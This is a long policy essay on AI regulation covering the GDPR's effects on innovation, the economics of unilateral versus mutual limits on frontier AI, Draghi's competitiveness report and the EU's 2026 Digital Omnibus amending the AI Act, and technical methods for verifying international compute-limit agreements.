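The Next Web reports that about 30 percent of Europe's unicorns (startups worth more than $1 billion) moved abroad between 2008 and 2021, mostly to the United States. It says they left for capital, customers and a larger market, not because of the GDPR. It offers no survey of their motives, but the period begins ten years before the law took effect.

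Moving wouldn't have freed them from the GDPR if they kept their European users. A company can escape such a rule only by giving up the market, and few large companies want to. Bradford notes that Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft have extended GDPR protections to their users worldwide. She calls the spread of EU rules through global companies the "Brussels effect".

A country's cap on the size of training runs would be easier to escape, because a developer could train the same model in a data centre abroad. The country could ban the sale of models trained above the cap, but its citizens would then go without products that people elsewhere could buy. The threat to relocate is therefore much more serious for some limits on frontier AI than for privacy law or most of the AI Act.

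### Rules that prompt innovation

In 1991 the economist Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could make companies more innovative, an idea economists call the Porter hypothesis. A company that has to redesign its product may discover savings it had overlooked. It may also gain a head start in selling the new technology if other countries adopt similar rules.

Meyers and de Streel's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) distinguishes narrow, weak and strong claims about how regulation affects innovation. The narrow claim is that rules change the direction of innovation but don't necessarily increase it. The weak claim is that they cause some innovations that would not otherwise have happened. The strong claim is that the gains exceed the cost of compliance, so companies become more productive overall. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow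 and weak claims. The strong claim is more controversial. Some analyses that pool many earlier studies support it, but one critical review found the evidence inconclusive at best. The paper had support from several regulators and companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, but its conclusions don't consistently favour either side.

Nearly all this research concerns the environment, and very little examines whether the hypothesis applies to digital rules. Europe had a famous success in telecommunications in the 1990s, when the EU required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, and Nokia and Ericsson, which had helped develop it, became world leaders. Lawmakers hoped the GDPR would create a thriving European industry in privacy technology, but that has not happened. Research that Bruegel cites found that the law did push some startups towards software that protects privacy, but other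 research suggests that it shifted companies from radical to incremental innovation.

Bradford cites Apple as an example of a company profiting from privacy. In April 2021 Apple began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Meta later said the change would cost it billions of dollars a year, and Meta's share price fell by 26 percent in February 2022, while Apple's advertising revenue rose sharply. But the change was largely Apple's own business strategy, and Apple could impose it on rivals because it controls the phone. The case shows that privacy can be profitable for a dominant company, but not that a privacy law will make companies more innovative.

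Meyers and de Streel think rules are most likely to encourage innovation when they correct a real market failure, set ambitious goals and leave companies free to choose how to meet them. Companies also need a realistic alternative to their current practices. A requirement that AI agents stay inside their test environments could meet these conditions. Developers don't bear all the harm when an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, so the market alone gives them too little reason to prevent it. A rule that let developers choose the method would reward those who found the best one.

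A cap on compute would also encourage innovation, because developers would have a stronger incentive to get more capability out of each chip. If they succeeded, they could build models the cap was meant to prevent without exceeding it, and governments would have to keep lowering the cap.

### From privacy to dangerous capabilities

The GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, but a limit on frontier training would directly affect only a few very large companies. The finding that the GDPR hurt small firms most is therefore a much better reason to worry about broad laws such as the AI Act than to oppose a training cap. A cap would affect small firms indirectly, by slowing improvements in the models they build on.

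The lesson about unpredictable success applies better to AI. Janßen and colleagues could at least count the apps that never appeared, but nobody can list what people would have done with a general model that no company trained. Meyers and de Streel point out that digital innovation often comes from unexpected places. Few people had considered OpenAI a world leader in technology before it released ChatGPT. A limit on frontier models could therefore cause larger losses than anyone can show in advance, though the harms it prevents could also be larger than anyone can show.

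The biggest difference between the GDPR and a limit on dangerous AI capabilities is the harm each is meant to prevent. The GDPR protects people against many small intrusions, and studies of its costs mostly leave out the value of this protection. Janßen and colleagues, for instance, say that the law has substantial costs "whatever the privacy benefits". A limit on dangerous capabilities is meant to prevent something rarer and much worse, so a study that counted only its costs would miss most of what matters.

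The delay costs calculated earlier show that whether a limit is worthwhile depends heavily on the missing numbers. Suppose a limit postpones all the benefits of AI by a year and lowers the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. If the delay costs $200 billion, the limit is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 2 percentage points. If the delay costs $2.1 trillion, it has to lower the chance by more than 21 points. Someone who expects large benefits from AI therefore needs stronger evidence of danger before supporting a delay, although the abilities that would make AI so valuable may also make it more dangerous.

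A limit must also reduce the risk in practice. Bradford acknowledges that regulators were slow to enforce the GDPR and often imposed modest fines, so companies may have paid to comply while the public gained little. A badly enforced limit on AI could likewise be expensive without preventing harm.

### Delay and lost ground

A limit can cause two kinds of loss, which the growth argument often treats as one. The absolute loss is the benefit that a country delays or gives up, whatever other countries do. If a new medicine arrives a year late, patients suffer equally whether or not a rival country also waits. The relative loss is what a country loses to rivals that don't adopt the limit, such as customers, investment and engineers.

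In an invented example, a country that adopts a limit loses 2 to delay. If it adopts the limit alone, it also loses 5 in market share to its rival, for a total loss of 7. If both countries adopt it, each loses only 2. A country that adopts the limit also avoids harm worth 4 that its own companies would otherwise cause it. The table shows each country's net result, with the first country's listed first.

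| Invented example | Second country adopts the limit | Second country does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First country adopts the limit** | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| **First country does not** | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

A country that adopts the limit alone ends up 3 worse off than if neither country had a limit, but if both adopt it, each ends up 2 better off. The growth argument is therefore strongest against acting alone. The market share that a country loses by acting alone isn't a loss to the world as a whole, since its rival gains it.

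An agreement may also reduce the absolute cost of limits. Bruegel argues that EU digital laws create value mainly by replacing different national rules with common ones. Similarly, a developer that sells in many countries would rather pass one safety test than a different one in each.

Agreement doesn't remove the absolute cost, though. If the limit prevented harm worth only 1, it would leave both countries worse off even if both kept to it. Anyone who expects AI to bring enormous benefits and little danger can therefore consistently oppose mutual limits too. If the limit prevented harm worth 8, a country should adopt it alone, provided the harm comes from its own companies. When a rival's AI can cause the same damage across the border, a country that acts alone bears the full cost of its limit but gets only part of the protection.

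Mutual limits also affect leaders and followers differently. A ceiling on capability stops the leader at once but lets the follower continue until it catches up. If Chinese models trail American ones by seven months, a ceiling at today's American level would not constrain China for seven months and would erase the American lead. A rule that slowed both countries' progress by the same proportion would lengthen the time China needs to catch up. The leader therefore has reason to prefer a limit on pace, and the follower a ceiling, even if they agree about the danger.

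Suppose a ceiling in the invented example also transfers 3 in market share from the leader to the follower. The leader would then lose 5 to prevent harm worth 4, so it refuses. The follower would gain 5 overall, so it could offer the leader something worth between 1 and 5, perhaps in trade, and both would still gain. Under a limit on pace, the leader might have to compensate the follower instead.

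Countries without frontier AI companies have little market share to lose, but delaying AI development would still postpone the benefits they expect from using it, and they may fear being left without access. A deal between the two leading powers could also push developers into a third country, and both powers would then lose ground to a country outside the deal.

Cheating also brings it back. In the table, a country that secretly breaks the agreement gets 5 instead of 2, while its partner falls from 2 to −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise alone won't prevent cheating. Even a country that intends to keep its word should sign only if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to do the same, because below that level the expected result is worse than having no agreement. But if quick detection kept the cheater's gain in market share below 2, a country would do better by complying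 than by cheating.

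## How competitiveness reports changed AI rules

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 without waiting for the United States or China to adopt similar rules, so European companies had reason to fear losing ground to rivals. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, then published the best-known case that Europe was falling behind. In July 2026, an amending law postponed most of the Act's high-risk duties six days before they were due to take effect. Several other pressures also favored postponement, so it is hard to tell how much his report contributed.

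### What Draghi wrote about AI

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, asked Draghi for the report in September 2023, and he delivered *The future of European competitiveness* a year later. He argued that Europe's slow growth is largely a problem of technology. Outside the main information-technology sectors, labour productivity grew by 0.6 percent a year in the EU between 2000 and 2019 and by 0.8 percent in the United States, so much of the gap in productivity growth came from the information-technology sectors. He feared that AI would widen that gap.

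According to his figures, only 11 percent of EU companies used AI, against an official target of 75 percent by 2030. The United States produced 73 percent of the large general-purpose models released since 2017, and China produced 15 percent. Venture investors put about $8 billion into AI in the EU in 2023, compared with $15 billion in China and $68 billion in the United States.

Like Bradford, Draghi blamed Europe's weakness in AI partly on scarce capital, too few skilled people and a fragmented market. He called the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act "commendable" but thought the laws' complexity and overlaps could keep European companies out of early AI innovation. He also objected that the AI Act put extra duties on general-purpose models trained above a compute threshold that some leading models already exceeded. According to ANSA (2024), he was blunter in public, saying of the two laws,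 "We are killing our companies."

The Draghi report's evidence on regulation is weaker than its evidence on investment. It counts about 100 EU laws on technology, but a count of laws doesn't show what they cost. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Balancing EU Digital Regulation*, from a technology industry lobby, gives a similar total of 98, up from about 45 at the end of 2019. It puts the growth at 30 percent a year, but a rise from 45 to 98 in five years is about 17 percent a year.

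Draghi also compared roughly 13,000 acts that the EU passed between 2019 and 2024 with about 3,500 American federal laws and 2,000 resolutions. Of the EU acts, 515, or 4 percent, went through the ordinary legislative procedure. More than 5,700 were implementing acts, which settle the details of existing laws. In the United States, federal agencies do much of that work, but the American figures leave out agency rules because they cover only what Congress passed. Draghi acknowledged that the two systems are hard to compare and that nobody has a good measure of the total regulatory burden. Much of his remaining evidence is opinion. In a 2023 survey by the European Investment Bank, for example, 61 percent of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to long-term investment.

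He concluded that the EU faced "an unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules to encourage investment, yet he wanted the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". That can work where two laws demand the same paperwork, because removing the duplicate doesn't reduce anyone's protection. But the trade-off is real when a duty does protect people, and the report offers no way to decide how much protection to give up.

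### More government as well as less

Most of Draghi's AI proposals called for more government action. He wanted the EU to expand its public supercomputers and let startups train models on them, perhaps in exchange for shares. He proposed EU funding for specialised models in ten industries, including cars, medicine, energy and defence, and protection from competition law for companies that pooled their data to build them. He also recommended a programme to attract skilled people and a new law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, to organise much of this.

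He asked the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and the GDPR, apply the GDPR uniformly, and review its main AI laws about every three years. He also wanted national "sandboxes", where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, to work the same way across the EU. His chapter on computing and AI did not propose delaying the AI Act; that proposal came a year later.

The half of the programme that relaxes rules has moved faster than the half that builds computing capacity. The European Commission proposed a cloud and AI law in June 2026, alongside its *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). That was 21 months after Draghi recommended such a law, and the proposal still had to pass through the legislature. The pause in the high-risk rules was law ten months after he called for it. A looming deadline explains part of the difference, and so does money, because a postponement needs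 no budget, unlike supercomputers.

*Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, found in January that progress on Draghi's recommendations had been slow. CERRE also noted that priorities had shifted since Donald Trump's re-election. Governments now worried more about depending on American technology and wanted European substitutes. CERRE warned that poorly targeted support for these substitutes could use up money that Europe needs for new inventions. Draghi had similarly written that it was too late to build a challenger to the big American cloud companies.

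### From the report to the regulation

The European Commission says on its web page about Draghi's report, *The future of European competitiveness*, that his recommendations fed into von der Leyen's political guidelines and her instructions to the commissioners, and then into the Competitiveness Compass, a five-year plan for the economy. But von der Leyen published her guidelines in July 2024, almost two months before the report appeared. She may have seen his drafts or already agreed with him. The campaign for simpler rules did not begin with Draghi, since he urged the EU to carry out a 25 percent cut in reporting duties that it had already announced.

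The Compass came out on 29 January 2025. Bird & Bird's *Competitiveness Compass outlines vision for Europe’s digital future* describes its three aims as closing the innovation gap, combining lower emissions with competitiveness, and reducing dependence on other countries. In the Compass, the Commission also promised a series of "omnibus" laws, each of which would amend several existing laws.

Pressure on the AI Act itself grew that summer. In July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, among them ASML, Siemens and the AI developer Mistral, asked von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". More than 50 civil society groups, including Access Now and the European Consumer Organisation, wrote the same month to oppose any delay. Draghi sided with the companies on 16 September. Kroet and Genovese reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks* that he called the Act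 "a source of uncertainty" and wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks".

He no longer seemed worried about general-purpose models. He said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications and that a code of practice signed by most big developers had clarified their responsibilities. Within a year, his main criticism had shifted from the duties on powerful models to those on particular uses.

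The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, were expected to agree on a text in late April 2026, but a dispute over AI in products already covered by EU safety law delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They settled the dispute in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July.

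### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), to give the omnibus its official name, changed the AI Act's timetable and some of its content.

| Rule | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
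| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI that makes sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | From 2 August 2025 | No delay |

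The effects of the 16-month delay for high-risk uses will last beyond 2027 for some products. A company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The AI Act already contained this exemption, and the omnibus clarified that it covers every later unit of the model. The later date therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption and gives their makers a reason to avoid significant design changes.

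Some products will no longer be classed as high-risk. The narrower definition of "safety component" now excludes AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient. Machinery will be regulated under its own safety law, which the Commission must update with equivalent requirements by August 2028.

In other places, lawmakers made the omnibus stricter than the Commission's proposal. The Commission had wanted to drop the requirements that companies train their staff and that developers register systems they exempt from the high-risk category. Parliament and the Council kept both requirements in weaker form. The ban on sexual images applies to developers as well as users, and a developer breaks it by selling a system that is designed to make such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

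The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the Office now has sole authority over applications that a company builds on its own model, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Union gave it powers to demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, and told the Commission to staff it adequately. A large American developer therefore deals with fewer regulators, but the AI Office has more power over it.

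The omnibus delayed the EU's rules for software that sorts job applications, but it kept the rules that matter most for limits on frontier AI, shown in the last row of the table. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models, including those that might help somebody build a weapon. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they work. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs to this group. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

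### How much the report caused

Draghi asked for a pause and the EU introduced one, but at least three other explanations fit the same sequence.

The official reason for postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems is that Europe wasn't ready. The Act tells companies what a high-risk system must achieve and leaves technical standards to spell out how. European standards bodies were supposed to finish these in April 2025 and missed the deadline. Many member states were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the rules. The EU cites these delays in the omnibus as its reason for the new dates, because complying without standards would have been much more expensive for companies. The delays would probably have forced some postponement even without Draghi's report on competitiveness.

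The Commission's first draft supports this explanation. It would have started the high-risk duties a few months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council removed the condition and fixed those dates. Companies can plan better with a fixed date, but they now have until December 2027 even if the standards are ready early.

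Late standards explain only part of the omnibus. The duty to train staff had applied since February 2025 and needed no technical standard, yet the EU weakened it on competitiveness grounds, saying it burdened small companies. The EU had already postponed other rules for that reason alone. In April 2025 it delayed companies' duties to report on sustainability, one of Draghi's three main examples of burdensome law, even though the first set of reporting standards had been in force for more than a year.

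Company lobbying is harder to separate from Draghi's influence. The chief executives asked for a delay two months before he did, but they could already cite his 2024 report. Colorado offers a partial comparison. Its legislature passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and, after businesses complained, postponed it in August 2025 before it took effect. Draghi played no part in that decision, so company objections can evidently produce a delay without a prominent report to support them.

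American pressure was also strong. In August 2025 Trump threatened "substantial additional tariffs" on countries whose laws target American technology companies, and the Commission replied that regulating its own market was its "sovereign right". The omnibus kept the duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on those companies, while many of the duties it delayed fall on European manufacturers and software firms. This suggests that the threat did not dictate the omnibus, though it could still have made the Commission less willing to fight over rules it already found hard to apply.

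Internal drafts could show whether officials were already preparing a delay before September 2025. If they were, Draghi's speech that month did not prompt it, though his report might have. Records of meetings could show whether officials chose 16 months because of the standards bodies' timetable or the companies' letter. If the standards are complete by late 2027 and the EU postpones the duties again, that would suggest that unfinished standards were not the main reason for the first delay.

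The evidence so far suggests that the EU had to move the date in 2026 mainly because standards were missing. Draghi's report probably had more influence on the decision to go beyond this technical fix and loosen other rules, because it made simplification respectable.

### Too far, or not far enough

The Commission and the lawmakers maintain that the omnibus simplifies the AI Act without reducing protection. That claim is fair for duplicate paperwork but not for the delay. If a biased program rejects someone for a job in early 2027, that person can still rely on discrimination and data protection law, but the AI Act will not yet have required the program's maker to test it for bias. The civil society groups also argued in their letter that nobody had shown "credible evidence" that loosening the rules was necessary or would work. Draghi's remarks about the difficulty of measuring the burden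 give them some support.

Industry groups had wanted further changes to the rules. Within weeks of the Draghi report's publication, *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the American think tank ITIF, used it to call for amendments to the AI Act, while conceding that outright repeal was politically impossible. ITIF also misstated the period for Draghi's figure on unicorns that moved abroad as 2008 to 2011 instead of 2008 to 2021, which made the figure more dramatic.

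The omnibus delays the high-risk duties but keeps nearly all of them, so a firm that sells hiring software has more time to prepare but much the same work to do. A company that hoped for a much lighter law could reasonably call the change cosmetic. If compliance costs hold European companies back, the omnibus mostly postpones those costs to 2027 and 2028. The delay still matters a great deal to a startup that has to raise money in the meantime, and to people the Act would have protected during that period.

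The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), which briefs members of Parliament, doubted that simplification would be enough to increase innovation. Bruegel had similar doubts about Draghi's diagnosis when his report came out. Draghi blamed Europe's weakness in cloud computing partly on the high price of electricity and land, but American companies pay the same prices when they build data centres in Europe. Bruegel thought the bigger problem was that European firms offered a poorer range of software and services. If so, simplifying the rules would do little to improve what they offer.

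### Reports that did the same job elsewhere

The United States had produced an earlier competitiveness report that focused more on the military. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its members included senior people from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which did business with the government. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to compete with China in AI and could lose its lead within a decade.

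The commissioners wanted the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, subsidise chip factories and train its own digital workforce. They also recommended tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment, coordinated with the Netherlands and Japan. In 2022 Congress approved $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, and the Biden administration imposed broad controls on sales of advanced chips and equipment to China. As with the Draghi report, it is hard to say how much of this the commission's report caused. A worldwide chip shortage had already alarmed Congress, and lawmakers had authorised a chip programme two months before the final report came out.

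Fear of falling behind led the commissioners to reject one international limit and propose another, much narrower one. They opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because nobody could reliably verify it and they expected China and Russia to ignore their promises. But they wanted the United States to seek a commitment from both countries that only people would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

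Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 focused on growth. Matt Clifford, who had co-founded a firm that invests in startups, wrote it for the government, and ministers accepted all 50 of its recommendations. Clifford proposed increasing public computing power at least twentyfold by 2030, setting up zones where data centres could get planning permission and electricity faster, and opening more public data to developers. He wanted regulators to report every year on how they had helped AI innovation, but he also wanted the government to keep funding its AI Safety Institute, which tests frontier models.

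Britain had no equivalent of the AI Act to postpone. The governing Labour Party had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government had not yet published a bill when the plan appeared. A report can strengthen the case for leaving such a promise unfulfilled, but it is even harder to show that a report led to the absence of a law than to the delay of one.

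All three reports recommended more public money, more computing power and more trained people. They differed over rules largely because existing law differed. Draghi had a large body of EU law to trim. Schmidt's commission wrote for the United States, which had hardly any law on civilian AI, and asked for new restrictions on what companies could sell to China. A government that takes competitiveness seriously can therefore adopt more limits on AI, provided that those limits constrain its rivals.

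### Whether Europe can still lead by example

The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules abroad, works in two ways, and the omnibus affects each differently. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because maintaining two versions of a product costs more than maintaining one. Governments may also copy the rule into their own law.

The AI Act is most likely to change how companies behave outside Europe through its duties on general-purpose models, which the EU has kept. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in Europe has tested the same model that it sells in Brazil. Hiring software, which the Act treats as high-risk, is easier to adapt to each country, so the high-risk duties would probably have spread less even if the EU had not delayed them.

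EU rules spread beyond Europe only if access to the EU market is worth more to companies than the cost of complying. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation there. Draghi feared such absences, which also limit Europe's power to set terms.

Even before the omnibus, only some governments were copying the EU's AI rules. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 with special duties for "high-impact" AI, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill that month which sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. But a Canadian bill with similar features died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, and in May 2025 Japan passed a law that relies mainly on voluntary cooperation.

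The delay may matter more from now on, because other governments cannot learn from Europe before 2028 whether high-risk rules work or what they cost. South Korea's law took effect in January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year before fines, so South Korea may have useful experience to share before the EU does. Opponents of such laws can also point out that even the EU found its timetable unworkable.

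The omnibus gives the EU's partners two reasons for caution in negotiations. The EU missed its own deadline, partly because its members had not appointed regulators, so partners may wonder how promptly it would carry out an international agreement. They may also suspect that a tariff threat helped bring about the omnibus, whatever the Commission replied at the time, and if they believe it did, they will threaten again.

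The EU could still contribute to an international agreement on testing or reporting. It controls access to a market of about 450 million people, and its AI Office can demand information from frontier developers that most governments never see. These powers would not help with an agreement on military AI, because the AI Act exempts systems built only for military, defence or national security purposes, and EU members have kept control of national security. Even if the Act had not been weakened, it would have been a model only for rules on civilian AI.

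## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

Two states could agree that neither will let anyone train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations without notifying the other. The United States had a similar domestic rule from October 2023 to January 2025, when an executive order required developers to report training runs above that size (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). California now regulates developers who exceed the same threshold. A government can question its own companies and fine them for lying, but it has no such power over companies in a rival state.

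An inspector checking the agreement would need to know where all the chips are, what the known chips have been used for, and whether each declared training run was the size its owner claimed. The location of the chips matters most, because a state could show inspectors a compliant data centre and train a prohibited model somewhere else.

### How big a site would break the rule

Researchers often measure computing power in H100s, after an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Chips in a large training run spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40 percent of that speed, one H100 does about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day, and a run of 10²⁶ calculations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish it in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. The chips in Nvidia's later GB200 systems are more than twice as fast, so about 13,000 of them, or some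 180 racks, could finish it in the same time.

The next table repeats this calculation for two other thresholds. The EU's AI Act uses the lowest of the three. The power figures are based on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts.

| Calculations in the run | H100s needed for 100 days | GB200 chips needed for 100 days | Power for the H100s |
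|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 1,300 | 3 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 13,000 | 29 megawatts |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 130,000 | 290 megawatts |

A patient developer needs fewer chips. Over a full year, 8,000 H100s drawing 8 megawatts would reach 10²⁶.

### Satellite images and power use

The 29-megawatt site would be fairly easy to see from orbit. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of the cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, but it usually has cooling towers or chiller plants that are unusually large for its size. A building with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. One program for recognising data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four below that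 size.

By that standard, an inspector could easily miss a 100-day run at the EU's threshold or the patient developer's 8-megawatt site. But the 10-megawatt cutoff is based on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

States already use satellites, which need no permission from the country below but reveal little beyond the outside of a building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and most of them may not be doing anything the agreement covers.

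Electricity records can add to the evidence if the power company cooperates. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings are also weak evidence of what known chips are computing.

A state that tried to hide a site could make it even harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a range that includes the example site.

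### Counting and locating chips

Tracking AI chips is probably easier than searching for data centres. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it until someone installs it in a registered data centre. This looks feasible because the supply chain is narrow. For example, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that these chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten think such a system, which is still a proposal, could account for nearly all new chips.

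Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is more than 30 times as many as the example needs, though one owner is unlikely to hold them all. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch has identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the total, partly because it looked only for large sites.

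A register would also reveal each state's computing power, including at military sites. A state that expected an agreement could stockpile chips before joining.

A trusted server could also estimate a chip's location by sending it a question that only that chip should be able to answer and timing the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the area without revealing the exact building. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer from an approved location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore says this method would probably need better security than current chips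 have.

Governments that restrict chip exports have a reason to develop these checks even without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates video inspection of data centres as relatively established and intrusive mainly during setup, and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer as new. Using both to enforce export rules would show how well they work before an agreement depended on them.

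### Declarations and site visits

Inspectors could visit data centres, compare the chips with the owner's declaration, and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes such inspections as deployable now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. According to research it cites, the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet feasible.

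Counting a site's chips shows only what the site could do. To check what it did, inspectors could use what researchers call compute accounting. The owner records every job the chips ran, and the inspectors confirm enough of the record to show that too little chip time was left for a forbidden run.

Inspectors can rule out a large training run by checking only part of a site's computing time. In 100 days, a site with 50,000 H100s provides 5 million chip-days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 2.9 million, so inspectors can rule one out once they have confirmed that more than 2.1 million chip-days, or 42 percent, went to other work. But a state with ten such sites has 50 million chip-days and might divide a run among them. Inspectors would then have to account for 94 percent of the computing time across all ten.

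Visits are one of the most revealing methods, but a state might refuse them, as the earlier example of a data centre shared with a defence ministry showed. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit suggests that the owner could instead remove the storage drives from selected servers and send the servers to a neutral site. This would keep foreign inspectors out of the building but would not by itself prove what the servers had been used for.

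### Checking a run without seeing the model

Shavit's paper describes an early and influential design for solving that problem. The design combines records on the chip with records that the developer keeps.

At random moments, the chip's firmware, its built-in software, would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The timing would be random so that the developer could not swap in a fake beforehand. The developer would keep the copy, and the chip would record only a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can calculate from the copy but that can't be turned back into it. The developer would also save a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

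When an inspector found a hash, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run that led to it. The two sides would then test the transcript together under secure conditions rather than repeat the whole run, which would take as much compute as the original. If the system worked, the inspector would learn how much compute the run took and, if the agreement required it, other facts such as whether the training data included code for cyberattacks. The inspector would not receive the model or the data.

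Under this design, inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. Suppose 29,000 of the world's 20 million AI chips took part in an undeclared run and each made a record every ten days on average. After a month, about 95 percent of the participating chips, or 0.138 percent of all chips, would hold evidence. The chance of missing that evidence after inspecting n random chips is (1 − 0.00138)ⁿ, which falls to 10 percent at about 1,700 chips. Records made before the run passed the limit would not prove a violation, so Shavit promises reliable detection only for runs at least twice the limit. An agreement could allow for this by setting the inspectors' trigger at half the real limit.

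Shavit estimated how many inspectors it would take to have a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ calculations anywhere in the world within a month. They would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each could examine 1,000, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate is a useful indication of scale, but it leaves out the cost of tracking chips, securing them and analysing the records.

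The technical problems are harder. Many chips already in use lack the security features that the design requires. The same chips do other scientific computing, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no easy way for firmware to distinguish that work from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and a cheat could hide training runs on them. Training runs are also hard to repeat exactly, so a repeated run may not match the record even when no one has cheated.

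### From designs to working devices

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper largely by researchers at RAND, examines how to build such a system that does not depend on one device. It identifies six kinds of evidence, three technical and three from people, that could eventually work largely independently of each other.

Security features inside chips could give the clearest view of what the chips do. But each state would have to trust chips that a rival may have designed, and might have to replace its old chips. Network taps, which copy the traffic between chips, would be easier to add to existing data centres. Inspectors could compare this traffic with the work the owner declared.

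The remaining technical approach uses sensors that measure quantities such as power draw. Inspectors would repeat parts of the declared work on separate computers that both sides trusted, and use the sensors to check whether the declared jobs accounted for everything the chips had done. States would have to build these computers, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order".

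Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified. They still expect that states could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. This warning deserves at least as much weight as their long-run optimism, because answers that are plausible in theory offer little protection against an intelligence service.

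In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a rough estimate in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of add-on device for existing chips in less than two years. They thought most other verification methods needed years of research.

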